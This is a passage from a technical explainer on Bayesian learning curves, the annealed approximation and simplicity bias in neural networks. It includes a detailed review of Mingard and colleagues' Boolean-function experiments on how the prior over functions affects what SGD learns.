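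C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

which replaces (1 − ε)^m both in the factor and in Z(m). In Mingard's thesis the corresponding formula multiplies this ratio by (1 − ε)^m as well, which counts survival twice.

According to the preprint, the two forms are close when ε is small and m is large, but m must also be small compared with N. With 64 training inputs out of 128, a function that makes a single mistake survives with probability exactly 50 per cent, but (1 − ε)^m gives 60.5 per cent. For a function that makes 16 mistakes, the exact probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly 40 times too high. The formula overestimates survival because it assumes independent draws, and 64 of those would cover only about 50 different inputs.

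Drawing training inputs without replacement from a finite set can also eliminate a function with certainty. A function that is wrong on 16 of the 128 inputs labels only 112 correctly, so it cannot fit a training set of 113 different inputs. If the inputs were drawn independently, it would always have some chance of fitting the training set.

Drawing without replacement also changes which error determines the next step. If f has fitted m inputs, all k of its mistakes are among the N − m inputs that remain. Its error on unseen inputs is therefore

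k/(N − m) = ε·N/(N − m).

The chance that f labels the next new input correctly is 1 minus this unseen error. Repeating the earlier algebra with the finite-set Z(m), we find

Z(m+1)/Z(m) = 1 − (average error on unseen inputs).

With one more example, a function still gains if its unseen error is below the average unseen error. Comparing errors over the full list gives the same result, because the two errors differ only by the factor N/(N − m), which is the same for every surviving function. The factor does matter for learning curves, where unseen error can stay high even as the total number of mistakes falls. For photographs, N is so large that the two errors are practically equal.

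### When some training labels are wrong

Suppose there are two possible labels and each training label is flipped independently with probability η, where η is below one half. A function with true error ε now agrees with a random training label in two cases: it is right and the label is right, or it is wrong and the label is wrong too. The total probability is

(1 − ε)(1 − η) + εη = 1 − η − ε(1 − 2η).

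Raising this to the power m and dividing by the new Z(m) gives the training factor for the zero-one likelihood. Functions with lower true error still have higher factors, and a function still gains from the next example if its true error is below the average. At η = 50 per cent, the factor does not depend on ε because the labels carry no information.

When labels are noisy, this formula poorly describes what happens on any particular training set, because it averages over all training sets, including the rare ones that each function can fit. With 100 examples and no noise, the factor of a function with 5 per cent error is about 0.6 per cent of the perfect function's factor. Adding 10 per cent noise raises this only to 1.1 per cent. But the perfect function fits a training set only if all 100 labels are correct, which happens about once in 38,000 sets. A typical set has about ten wrong labels,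 so the zero-one likelihood eliminates the perfect function and leaves only functions that reproduce every wrong label.

Networks can fit wrong labels. Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the labels in a training set of 1,000 MNIST images and trained networks until the networks fitted every label. They treat the corrupted labelling as a more complex target function, so the labels count as exact and the zero-one likelihood needs no noise term. But a network that fits these labels perfectly has learned the corruption as well as the digits.

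### Penalties instead of elimination

A gentler likelihood multiplies a function's probability by e^(−β) for each training mistake, where β is a positive number. One random example then multiplies it by 1 with probability 1 − ε and by e^(−β) with probability ε. The average is

(1 − ε) + εe^(−β) = 1 − ε(1 − e^(−β)),

and for m independent examples it is

(1 − ε(1 − e^(−β)))^m.

Dividing by the matching Z(m) gives the factor. As β goes to infinity, e^(−β) goes to zero and the likelihood becomes the zero-one likelihood. At β = 0, mistakes carry no penalty and training has no effect. Mingard uses the same family of likelihoods in the thesis, but writes them in terms of the training error instead of the number of mistakes.

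A finite β effectively multiplies every error by 1 − e^(−β), so training still favours functions with lower error, but more slowly. If each mistake halves a function's probability, every error is effectively halved, and it takes about twice as many examples to separate functions with small errors. In the example with three groups, the perfect functions then reach the same probability as the 5 per cent group after about 273 examples instead of 135. A function still gains from the next example exactly when its error is below the current average.

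Penalties also solve the problem with noisy labels. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, Bayes' rule gives a likelihood of 1 − η for each label that f matches and η for each one that it doesn't. This amounts to choosing

β = ln((1 − η)/η).

With 10 per cent label noise, each training label that a function mismatches divides its probability by 9, relative to a match. The true function keeps a nonzero probability even if ten training labels are wrong, and it can still be more probable than a function that makes additional mistakes.

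Standard training instead reduces a loss that depends on the network's continuous output, not just on the predicted label. If the target for an example is +1 and any positive output counts as the correct label, a network that outputs 0.1 and one that outputs 0.9 both classify the example correctly, but their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.01. A likelihood of exp(−5 × squared error) would favour the second network by a factor of about 55.

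Such a likelihood changes the relative probabilities of weight settings that express the same function. The function's total probability then depends on how many of its settings give outputs close to the targets, so two functions with equal errors can have different factors. No choice of β can reproduce this difference in general.

A loss-based likelihood can also change the relative odds of two functions that both fit the training data, which the zero-one likelihood never does. In a thesis, Mingard studied an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer on MNIST, using a likelihood based on squared error. Mingard shrank the spread of the prior over weights and the assumed noise in the data together, at a fixed ratio. This leaves each function's prior probability unchanged but concentrates the posterior more and more tightly on a single function. As the posterior narrowed, accuracy on both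 training and test images levelled off, while the predictions continued to become more certain.

According to the preprint, trained networks may not follow the zero-one posterior exactly, and networks that stop at zero training error have often also reached a very low loss. A low training loss means that the outputs on the training set are close to their targets, but it doesn't fix the relative probabilities of functions that differ on other inputs.

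## Learning curves from the prior spread of errors

Because the training factor depends only on a function's error, we can predict how a network's average error falls with more data without knowing which functions it expresses. All we need is the prior spread of errors, ρ(ε), the amount of prior probability at each level of error. After m examples the spread becomes

ρ(ε)(1 − ε)^m / Z(m), with Z(m) = ∫ ρ(ε)(1 − ε)^m dε,

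and its mean is ε_G(m). A plot of ε_G(m) against m is a learning curve.

Bad functions usually far outnumber good ones, so ρ(ε) rises steeply with ε while (1 − ε)^m falls. Suppose that ρ is three times as large at 11 per cent error as at 10 per cent. Each example multiplies that ratio by 0.89/0.90, and after about 98 examples the threefold lead has gone. The reweighted spread peaks where the two effects balance:

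d ln ρ(ε)/dε = m/(1 − ε).

A larger m moves the peak to lower errors, where ln ρ climbs more steeply.

Schwartz and colleagues arrived at this picture by numerically exploring an entire ensemble of binary-weight networks on a simple Boolean task. They called the method exhaustive learning, and David Wolpert later objected to it. Levin, Tishby and Solla (1990) gave a version that also covers graded errors, such as squared error. As Bilbro and Van den Bout explain in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory* (1992), that version starts from g(w), the average likelihood that a network with weights w gives an example. The predicted performance after m examples is the prior average of g^(m+1) divided by the prior average of g^m. With the zero-one likelihood, g is 1 − ε, and the ratio is Z(m+1)/Z(m), which equals 1 − ε_G(m).

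Bilbro and Van den Bout tested the theory on a network of 20 units that learns the distribution of a set of numbers. They trained it 5,000 times on random sets of 40 numbers, and the predicted errors were qualitatively right. Replacing the prior with one skewed towards poor networks hardly changed the shape of the predicted curve beyond 20 examples.

### A spread with a simple formula

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Rethinking Generalisation*, found a family of spreads for which the whole curve has a one-line formula. They gave ρ the form of a beta distribution,

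ρ(ε) = ε^(a−1)(1 − ε)^(b−1) / B(a,b),

where B(a,b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average error before training is a/(a+b), so two equally common labels call for b = a, and k equally common labels for b = a/(k−1). Multiplying by (1 − ε)^m adds m to b and leaves a alone. The average error after m examples is therefore

ε_G(m) = a/(a + b + m).

The evenly spread prior in the earlier table is the case a = b = 1, which gives 1/(m+2).

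Good functions are rarer when a is larger. Functions with less than 10 per cent error make up about four millionths of the prior when a = b = 10, and about 10⁻⁴⁶ of it when a = b = 100. Yet the number of examples needed to bring the average error down to 10 per cent rises only from 80 to 800. As in the example with three groups, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior ratio.

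For large m, only the behaviour of ρ near zero matters, provided that functions with arbitrarily small errors exist. Suppose that ρ grows like ε^(a−1) there, whatever it does elsewhere. When m is large, only functions with errors of order 1/m still have much weight, and for them (1 − ε)^m is close to e^(−mε). The average error is then

∫ ε^a e^(−mε) dε / ∫ ε^(a−1) e^(−mε) dε = a/m.

The corrections are of order 1/m². When a is large, they can matter even after many examples. For instance, with a = b = 100 and 200 examples, a/m is 50 per cent, but the average error is 25 per cent.

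The beta formula also covers learners that stop before fitting every training example. Functions that make exactly l mistakes on the training set have an average error of (a + l)/(a + b + m). With a = b = 100 and m = 1,000, allowing five training mistakes raises the average error from 8.3 to 8.75 per cent. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett see this as one reason practitioners rarely need to find the exact minimum of the training error.

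Classical learning theory gives a different estimate of the number of examples needed. Guaranteeing with probability 1 − δ that every function that fits the examples has an error below ε takes about (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where H is the number of functions. For the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, with an error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 917 examples, although only 128 inputs exist. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett derive a similar expression, roughly 2(a + ln(1/δ))/ε, in which a replaces ln H. Their expression applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit, so it can hold even if a few of those functions have large errors.

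### All Boolean functions

If every function on N inputs is equally probable, a randomly drawn function is wrong on each input with probability one half, and its number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett approximate this with a beta distribution with a = b = N/2, which has the same mean and almost the same variance. The average error after m training examples is then N/(2N + 2m), so it doesn't drop much until m is comparable to N. (Their paper prints the denominator as 2N + m, which doesn't follow from their values of a and b.)

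A learner with a uniform prior gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average, and m independent draws leave an average fraction (1 − 1/N)^m of the N inputs unseen, so its exact average error is ½(1 − 1/N)^m. For N = 128 and m = 64, this is 30.3 per cent. The beta formula gives 33.3 per cent, and the annealed formula with the true binomial spread gives about 32 per cent.

At 1,000 examples, the exact error is about 0.02 per cent, while the beta formula gives 5.7 per cent. The beta distribution allows arbitrarily small errors, but with 128 inputs the smallest nonzero error is 1/128. Once the functions with one mistake are nearly gone, only the perfect function remains, and the error falls exponentially. The annealed formula with the binomial spread correctly gives this exponential fall, but its error settles at twice the exact error.

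### The perceptron

A perceptron with p continuous weights gives a true power law. Suppose another perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels and the inputs are Gaussian with no preferred direction. If the learner's weight vector makes an angle θ with the teacher's, the two disagree on a fraction ε = θ/π of inputs. The density of random weight vectors at angle θ is proportional to sin^(p−2) θ, so ρ grows like ε^(p−2) near zero error. Hence a = p − 1, and the annealed learning curve approaches (p − 1)/m, or about p/m.

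Here the exponent counts directions. There are p − 1 independent ways to turn the weight vector away from the teacher's, and each raises the error in proportion to the angle. Belcher, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *Generalisation and the Risk-Entropy Curve*, extend this to other networks. To keep the extra error below a small amount ε, a weight vector can move a distance of order ε in a direction where the error grows linearly, and of order √ε where it grows quadratically. If there are d₁ linear directions and d₂ quadratic ones, the volume of good weights shrinks as ε^(d₁ + d₂/2), which gives

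a = d₁ + d₂/2.

Directions that leave the error unchanged add nothing, so a can be much smaller than the number of weights. (Belcher and colleagues define their exponent as one less than this, which hardly matters for a large network.)

The value of a also depends on the inputs. If they all lie in a subspace of p′ dimensions, the other directions in weight space have no effect on the output and a falls to p′ − 1. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett contrast this with the standard measure of the perceptron's capacity, which still counts all p features.

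### What the exponent leaves out

In 2019, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett presented the exponent as the main thing that determines generalisation. Three years later, with Belcher, they argued that it mostly reflects the architecture and often has little to do with the errors people see in practice. Their example is a perceptron separating two overlapping Gaussian clouds. The best weight vector points from one cloud's centre to the other's. If the clouds are far enough apart for this vector to misclassify only 0.1 per cent of points, a vector 60 degrees away from it misclassifies about 6 per cent, compared with 33 per cent at the same angle in the teacher problem.

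When the classes differ in the inputs themselves, a large share of weight space already gives fairly low error. The error falls quickly at first and follows the power law only very late. Belcher and colleagues demonstrated this with a simpler rule that adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. In some cases the rule came close to the minimum error with orders of magnitude fewer examples than the power law suggests.

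They also estimated ρ for real networks. Random sampling almost never finds a low-error network, so they sampled weights with probability proportional to e^(−βε), where a larger β favours lower errors. The slope of ln ρ is approximately β at the average error the sampler reaches. Repeating this for many values of β and integrating the slope over ε gives ln ρ up to a constant.

For one convolutional network, they compared the correct labels for CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial labels for the same photographs. The artificial labels came from a network of the same architecture that they had trained on random labels, so some setting of the weights was certain to reproduce them perfectly. As the error decreased, ln ρ fell slowly with the correct labels, but it fell so fast with the artificial ones that even β = 1,000 barely brought the error below chance, so most of that curve is extrapolated.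 The researchers expect both tasks to have the same exponent a. If they are right, the large difference in difficulty comes entirely from parts of ρ that the exponent doesn't describe.

### The learning coefficient

The quantity a is much like the learning coefficient λ in Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings can express the same function. The theory scores each weight setting by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the log-probability it gives a label falls short of the label's true log-probability. The prior probability of weights with a divergence below a threshold δ shrinks roughly as δ^λ as δ decreases.

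Both a and λ measure how quickly the prior probability of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed error approaches its minimum, and flat directions lower both. For a power-law spread, the negative log marginal likelihood, −ln Z(m), grows as a ln m, and the matching term in Watanabe's theory is λ ln m. For large m, a/m and λ/m each give an average loss on new data.

But a and λ are based on different losses. Classification error in the teacher problem grows linearly with the angle, so each direction adds 1 to a. Divergence usually grows quadratically around the best weights, so an ordinary direction adds ½ to λ. A logistic regression with p weights (a perceptron that outputs probabilities) therefore normally has λ = p/2, while the teacher problem has a = p − 1.

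Watanabe's λ/m is also the exact leading term for predictions averaged over the posterior, whereas a/m describes a single randomly chosen function and relies on the annealed approximation. Watanabe's theorems don't apply directly to the zero-one likelihood, because a function that makes any mistakes gives probability zero to some true labels, which makes its divergence infinite. A network's measured λ therefore can't simply replace the coefficient a in its classification learning curve.

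### Sudden drops

In the perceptron with continuous weights, the peak of the reweighted spread moves smoothly towards zero error as training examples are added. In other problems the peak stays at a high error until the functions with zero error outweigh those near the peak, and then the average error drops sharply. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, showed how to distinguish these cases for finite sets of functions. They compare the logarithm of the number of functions at error ε with the penalty from training, −m ln(1 − ε), where m is the number of training examples. The largest error at which the logarithm equals or exceeds the penalty is an upper limit on the error of every function that fits the examples.

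Their main example is a perceptron whose p weights can only be +1 or −1. With 1,000 weights, the smallest nonzero error is 2 per cent, which comes from flipping one of the teacher's weights. Only 1,000 functions have this error, while more than 10¹⁸⁰ have errors near 26 per cent. Eliminating all the functions near 26 per cent takes about 1,448 examples. By then, each function with 2 per cent error has survived with a probability of around 10⁻¹³, so all 1,000 have almost certainly been eliminated too. With no good approximations left to lower the curve gradually, the limit jumps from about 26 per cent to zero.

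For large p, the upper limit on the error jumps at m = 1.448p. The replica method, a physics technique for averaging over training sets that lacks a full proof, predicts that the average error jumps at m = 1.245p, and computer enumeration with up to 32 weights is consistent with this. Under older bounds, the learner could need on the order of p^1.5 examples. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) compares this case with the perceptron with continuous weights, where the same calculation gives a smooth decline in error.

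The jump occurs only when at least one available function matches the task almost perfectly. When Haussler and colleagues excluded the true function from the set, the jump in the limit they studied shrank as the lowest error among the remaining functions grew. It disappeared once that error passed about 1.2 per cent.

Changing only the true function can also make a sudden drop gradual. Haussler and colleagues considered "and" statements about N random input bits, such as "x₁ and x₄". If the true function always outputs 1, a statement with i variables has an error of 1 − 2^(−i), so every wrong statement is wrong at least half the time. Each example rules out about half of the remaining variables, and soon after log₂ N examples (about ten for N = 1,024), only the true function is left. If the true function always outputs 0, the errors are 2^(−i) instead. Adding variables then gives better and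 better approximations, and the limit on the error of the worst surviving statement falls gradually.

A group of functions may also never show up in the curve, which Haussler and colleagues call shadowing. In the earlier example with three groups, the functions with 5 per cent error dominated for over a hundred examples. If those functions had held less than about three millionths of the prior instead of a thousandth, the perfect functions would have overtaken the chance-level ones first, after 20 examples, and the curve would have dropped straight from 50 per cent to almost zero.

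A jump in an upper limit on the error needn't appear in the actual error, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports doubts about whether these jumps do. Even when the posterior does jump, an algorithm may not find the solution. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves that the lowest achievable error for ±1 weights falls suddenly, but it also cites an argument that misleading intermediate states persist until at least m = 1.628p, which could trap methods that explore the weights by random moves.

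### Exponential curves in trained networks

A gap in ρ just above zero error should produce an exponential learning curve. If the best imperfect functions have error ε₁ and prior p₁, and the perfect ones have prior p₀, the average error for large m is about (p₁/p₀)ε₁(1 − ε₁)^m. Cohn and Tesauro looked for such curves in networks trained by gradient descent in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* In one pair of tasks, they used networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units. One task was to decide whether most of 50 binary inputs were 1, and the other was to decide whether 50 real inputs between 0 and 1 summed to more than 25. They trained 20 networks at each training-set size from 40 to 500.

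The error on the binary task fell exponentially, while the error on the real-valued task closely followed 1/m. A second pair of tasks, which required hidden units, showed the same contrast, though the exponential was less clear. Both kinds of curve therefore occur in practice, but it is less certain that a gap in ρ causes the exponential one, because preliminary checks on the binary task found no gap. Cohn and Tesauro suggested that the learning process might avoid the near-perfect solutions for some other reason, in which case the curve depends on more than the prior.

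### How training sets differ

All the formulas for ε_G(m) above use the annealed approximation, which averages the top and bottom of Bayes' rule separately. The exact calculation works out the average error of the survivors for each training set and then averages those results. The annealed one gives each training set extra weight in proportion to P(S), the prior probability that survives it:

annealed error = average of [P(S) × survivors' error] / average of P(S).

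The earlier example with four functions and one training example shows the effect.

| Training example | P(S) | Survivors' average error |
|---|---|---|
| 00, label 0 | 1.00 | 41.3% |
| 01, label 1 | 0.50 | 32.5% |
| 10, label 1 | 0.25 | 15.0% |
| 11, label 0 | 0.60 | 41.7% |

The plain average of the last column is 32.6 per cent, which is the exact answer. Weighting by P(S) gives 36.7 per cent, because it counts the example 00, which eliminates nothing, four times as much as the example 10, which eliminates three-quarters of the prior.

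A function with zero error fits every training set, so its exact average posterior is P(f) times the average of 1/P(S). By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1/P(S) is at least 1/Z(m), where Z(m) is the average of P(S). The annealed value P(f)/Z(m) is therefore never too high for such a function, and it is too low whenever P(S) varies, which is why the formula understated the true function's factor in this example.

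P(S) varies between training sets because similar functions make the same mistakes. Suppose each function in a group has 10 per cent error. On average, 12 per cent of the group fits all the examples in a training set of 20. If the functions err on unrelated inputs, roughly that share fits nearly every training set. If they all err on the same inputs, the whole group fits 12 per cent of training sets and none of the functions fit the rest.

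In between, each example removes a varying fraction of the group, so the surviving share is a product of m random numbers. A few training sets that remove unusually few functions pull up the average share, so the typical share is smaller than (1 − ε)^m. Functions with zero error always survive, so these fluctuations make survival fall more steeply as the error rises from zero. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude that the annealed curve is too pessimistic for large m, and conjecture that this holds generally.

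The annealed formula can't hold for every prior and every training-set size. For example, a prior might give 90 per cent of its probability to a function with 10 per cent error, nearly all the rest to one with 50 per cent error, and a negligible amount to a perfect function. If the two imperfect functions err on different inputs, the exact average error after one example is 15.6 per cent, but the annealed formula gives 12.3 per cent. The formula's result is too low because it gives very little weight to the one case in ten where the example eliminates the better approximation and leaves nearly all the probability on the worse one.

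### The perceptron's constants

For the perceptron with continuous weights, physicists have calculated the exact average for large p and m with the replica method, which Elizabeth Gardner brought to this problem in 1988. Belcher and colleagues rederive the result in terms of ρ. The exact average is 0.625p/m, while the annealed curve gives p/m, so the annealed curve overestimates the number of examples needed to reach a given small error by 60 per cent.

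In both calculations, the set of surviving weights shrinks so that the logarithm of P(S) falls by about p/m per example. In the annealed version, each example removes about the same small fraction of the survivors, but in reality many examples remove almost nothing and others remove a large part. Removing half of the survivors lowers the logarithm by 0.69, not 0.5, so a few large cuts produce the same fall with a smaller average fraction removed, and that average fraction is exactly the survivors' error on the next example.

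Marcu and Prügel-Bennett tried a correction without replicas. They used how often two random perceptrons with the same error disagree to estimate how much the surviving fraction varies. They describe the resulting curve as very close to Gardner's for large m/p, but their formulas imply a constant of about 0.81, which corrects only half of the error in the annealed constant. The estimate treats survivors as random perceptrons with the same error, but surviving the same examples has made them more alike.

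The constant also depends on which error-free weight vector the learner picks. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) lists the exact values for three choices.

| Calculation | Error for large m, as a multiple of p/m |
|---|---|
| Annealed, random error-free weights | 1 |
| Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's correction | about 0.81 |
| Exact, random error-free weights | 0.625 |
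| Exact, weights with the widest margin | 0.5005 |
| Exact, majority vote of all error-free weights | 0.442 |

The margin is the distance from the dividing plane to the nearest training input. Among planes that fit the training set perfectly, choosing the one with the widest margin lowers the error by a fifth compared with choosing at random. Belcher and colleagues note that the standard perceptron algorithm also picks slightly unrepresentative weights, and that it matches the exact curve for random weights only when some randomness is added.

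### When to trust the approximation

The annealed formula is exact if P(S) is the same for every training set, or if the survivors' error is uncorrelated with P(S). The difference between the two averages can't exceed the relative spread of P(S) multiplied by the spread of the survivors' error. If P(S) typically varies by 10 per cent of its mean and the error by 2 percentage points, the approximation is off by at most 0.2 percentage points.

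Large problems rarely meet this condition, because the logarithm of P(S) fluctuates by an amount of order √m, so P(S) can vary enormously. The approximation can fail even when test errors are stable. Buhot and colleagues found that the perceptron's error varies less and less between training sets as p grows, yet the annealed constant is still wrong, because very rare, easy training sets dominate the average of P(S).

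In the solvable cases, the approximation gets the general shape of the learning curve right. It gives the correct power of m for the perceptron with continuous weights. For the perceptron with ±1 weights, it correctly predicts a jump, but at 16 per cent too many examples. For the uniform prior over Boolean functions, the error it predicts is eventually twice the true error. The approximation is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a curve falls as a power law, exponentially or suddenly, but a poor guide to exact numbers of examples.

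There is no general way to calculate the correction for deep networks. Belcher and colleagues measured the annealed curve for a convolutional network with 1.1 million weights on MNIST and compared it with conventionally trained networks. Both curves dropped very quickly at first, but the trained networks did clearly better throughout. Part of that difference may come from the sampler, which might not have settled at low errors, or from gradient descent finding better functions than a random draw would.

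Some researchers avoid the approximation. Haussler and colleagues use the sum over surviving functions only as an upper bound. This bound is rigorous for finite sets but infinite, and so useless, for networks with continuous weights. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, takes the exact kind of average for networks with an optimised last layer, and obtains a bound that depends on the size of that layer instead of the total number of weights. Other calculations model SGD itself instead of a random draw. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reviews equations of this kind, in which the learning rate, batch size and training time all affect the learning curve.

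## The test on Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues had shown that random networks favour simple functions and that trained networks generalise well on simple data. But nobody had changed the prior to see whether performance changed with it, so some other property of networks might have caused the good performance. Mingard and colleagues varied the prior using the ten-layer tanh network described earlier, where σ_w, the spread of the initial weights, sets the strength of the simplicity bias.

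The σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 networks had the same number of layers, units and weights, so they could express the same functions. A theory based only on what a network can express would predict no difference between them. The Bayesian account predicts that the σ_w = 8 network will do worse on simple targets, because its P(K) is shifted towards complex functions.

### Errors on simple and complex targets

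The researchers chose target functions of seven bits with a wide range of Lempel-Ziv complexities. In each run, they picked 64 of the 128 inputs at random and trained a network with new initial weights on them, using a variant of SGD. They stopped training when the network first labelled all 64 correctly, then measured its error on the other 64. They did 1,000 runs for each target and each σ_w.

On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 network. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ fitting functions has an average error of 50 per cent on any target, and the errors of its individual picks are mostly between about 37 and 63 per cent.

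The two networks also made different kinds of mistakes. For targets with complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, the function that the σ_w = 1 network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network typically found functions more complex than the target.

No learner can beat chance on average over all possible targets. For any unseen input, half of the targets that agree with the training set assign label 0 and half assign label 1, so every prediction is wrong for half of them. A network that does well on simple targets must therefore do slightly worse than chance on others. For example, Mingard, Rees and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information* that the σ_w = 1 network did worse than random guessing on parity with five input bits and 16 training inputs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper that discusses the Boolean experiment, concludes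 that a simplicity prior has no justification in itself, so researchers should try to understand its assumptions.

The researchers generated targets by placing a chosen number of 1s at random among the 128 labels. Most of the simple targets produced this way have very few 1s or very few 0s, which could have made them too easy. If a target has only eight 1s, a network that always outputs 0 is right on 94 per cent of inputs. The supplementary experiments therefore included simple targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, such as 10011010 repeated 16 times, which depends only on the last three input bits. The σ_w = 1 network generalised well on these too, so its advantage isn't just a preference for constant outputs.

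### Whether the prior caused the difference

Changing σ_w alters the prior, but it also changes where SGD starts and how the weights move during training. ReLU networks are a useful control because raising σ_w changes their starting weights but hardly affects their prior. The researchers trained both kinds of network using either squared error or cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability.

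| Units | Loss | Effect of a larger σ_w on the prior | Effect on generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | Cross-entropy | Much weaker simplicity bias | Much worse |
| ReLU | Cross-entropy | Almost none | Little change |
| tanh | Squared error | Much weaker simplicity bias | Worse |
| ReLU | Squared error | Almost none | Worse |

The cross-entropy results match the Bayesian account's prediction. The last row shows that generalisation can also get worse while the prior over functions stays the same. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the fixed targets of +1 and −1 in squared error. Networks that start with large weights can reach these targets with small margins, meaning that the training inputs lie close to the boundary between labels. The prior is therefore one cause of poor generalisation at large σ_w, but not the only possible one.

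Values of σ_w below 1 provide another control. At σ_w = 0.5 and 0.1, the prior differed only slightly from the one at σ_w = 1, and the errors hardly changed.

Two five-bit functions, whose truth tables repeat 0011 and 1001 eight times, help separate the effect of prior probability from that of complexity. Both are simple, but random networks rarely produce the second. After training on 16 inputs, the σ_w = 1 network generalised well on the first and much less well on the second. With seven bits and 100 training inputs, it learned both the 1001 pattern and parity well. A low prior probability therefore made a function harder to learn, but more data could overcome this.

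Weight decay is a common technique that shrinks the weights during training. Mingard cautions that if a network starts at σ_w = 2 and strong weight decay shrinks its weights to the scale of σ_w = 1, the prior for σ_w = 1 may describe the trained network better. The prior at the starting scale worked well under the fairly standard settings of the Boolean experiments.

### A learner with a complexity limit

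To study overfitting directly, Mingard and colleagues barred learners from functions above a chosen complexity. They used 100 training inputs, which leaves 28 unseen inputs and 2²⁸ (about 268 million) functions that fit the training data, few enough to check every one. The uniform learner picked at random among the functions within the complexity limit that had the fewest training errors.

When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learner usually couldn't fit the training set. Its error on unseen inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. The error then rose roughly linearly with the limit, reaching 50 per cent once every function was available.

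The classical bound from the section on learning curves, (ln H + ln(1/δ))/m, may explain why the rise is linear. The number of available functions, H, roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so with m = 100 each bit adds ln 2/100, or about 0.7 percentage points, to the bound.

The researchers trained thousands of neural networks without any complexity limit and then discarded those whose functions were too complex. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity hardly affected the σ_w = 1 network's error. In 10,000 runs, that network found no function with complexity above about 70, while the σ_w = 8 network found none below about 70.

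The error curve of the σ_w = 1 network is flat partly because of the method. Once the complexity limit passes the most complex function found, raising it further can't change the average error. The stronger evidence is that none of the 10,000 runs produced a very complex function, although most of the functions that fit the data are very complex. So a network doesn't overfit merely because it can express complex functions. The uniform learner overfits because it gives each complex function that fits the same chance as each simple one.

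### Predicting the complexity of the learned function

The next test was whether the prior and the data together could predict what SGD finds. The training factor would give the answer if we could add up P(f)(1 − ε(f))^m over all the functions at each complexity, but there are far too many. Mingard and colleagues replaced the sum with a shortcut:

1. Measure P(K), the total prior probability at each complexity K, by drawing random weights.
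2. For a given target, find the five functions with the lowest error at each complexity.
3. Average (1 − ε)^m over those five functions.
4. Multiply this average by P(K).
5. Divide by the total over all complexities, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

As a formula, this is

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × [average of (1 − ε)^m over the five best functions of complexity K].

For step 2, the researchers checked all functions that differ from the target on at most five inputs (about 276 million) and sampled others that differ on more.

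The average in step 3 depends on the target but not on the network, so the curve is the same for both networks. It peaks near the target's complexity, because functions that are much simpler or much more complex must differ from the target on more inputs. The peak sharpens as m grows. If the best functions at some complexity each differ from the target on four inputs, the average is 0.36 at m = 32 and 0.04 at m = 100.

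The researchers compared the predictions with the complexities of the functions that SGD found in 1,000 runs, each with new initial weights and a new training set. They did this for the three targets above, for both values of σ_w and for m = 32, 64 and 100. The predicted histograms had roughly the right position and shape in every case. At m = 64 they also tested a wider range of targets, with complexities up to 143.5, and again found good agreement.

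Using only the best function at each complexity, or the best 50, made little difference to the predictions. The agreement also held for squared-error loss. For that loss, the researchers added a third histogram from a close approximation to the Gaussian process, made by training only the last layer of a network with 16,384 units per layer. This histogram resembled the other two.

Mingard and colleagues measured the agreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence between the predictions and the SGD results averaged 0.27 for one comparison and 0.28 for the other. These prediction errors were much smaller than the effect of changing the prior, since the divergence between the SGD results for σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 averaged 2.26.

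Statistical tests still found a difference between the predicted and observed average complexities in 16 of the 18 cases. With 1,000 runs in each case, such tests can detect quite small differences, so this doesn't refute the account. But the paper's abstract calls the prediction "accurate", which is true only of the broad position and shape of the histograms.

### What the shortcut leaves out

P(K) includes every function of complexity K, and most of them are nothing like the target, but the shortcut treats the whole group as if it fitted the data as well as its five best members. Mingard and colleagues argue that the functions with the smallest errors dominate the sum because (1 − ε)^m falls exponentially with m. However, the earlier learning curves showed that worse functions can still dominate if there are enough of them. The researchers call the approximation "rather crude" and justify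 it by its results, adding that a theoretical justification would be interesting to find.

A rough calculation suggests why the shortcut might work for functions more complex than the target. Suppose that each extra bit of complexity halves a function's prior. There are 128 functions that differ from the target on exactly one input, and describing one of them usually takes about seven more bits, to specify which input. Each has about 1/128 of the target's prior, so together they have about as much as the target. With a flat P(K), the shortcut also gives the two complexity levels equal prior weight, so their relative weight is about right. For functions with two or more mistakes, the larger number of functions offsets the lower prior of each in the same way.

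The cancellation fails for functions simpler than the target. A single function that makes one mistake but is seven bits simpler than the target has 128 times the target's prior. The shortcut again gives the two levels equal prior weight, so it understates how strongly the posterior should favour the simpler function. This matters because the σ_w = 1 network often settles on functions simpler than the target.

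The shortcut also predicts only the complexity of the learned function. A network could learn a function of the predicted complexity and still be wrong on most unseen inputs, because many functions share each complexity. Matching histograms therefore show that SGD usually reaches the expected complexity, but not that it finds functions of that complexity in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

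### The image experiments

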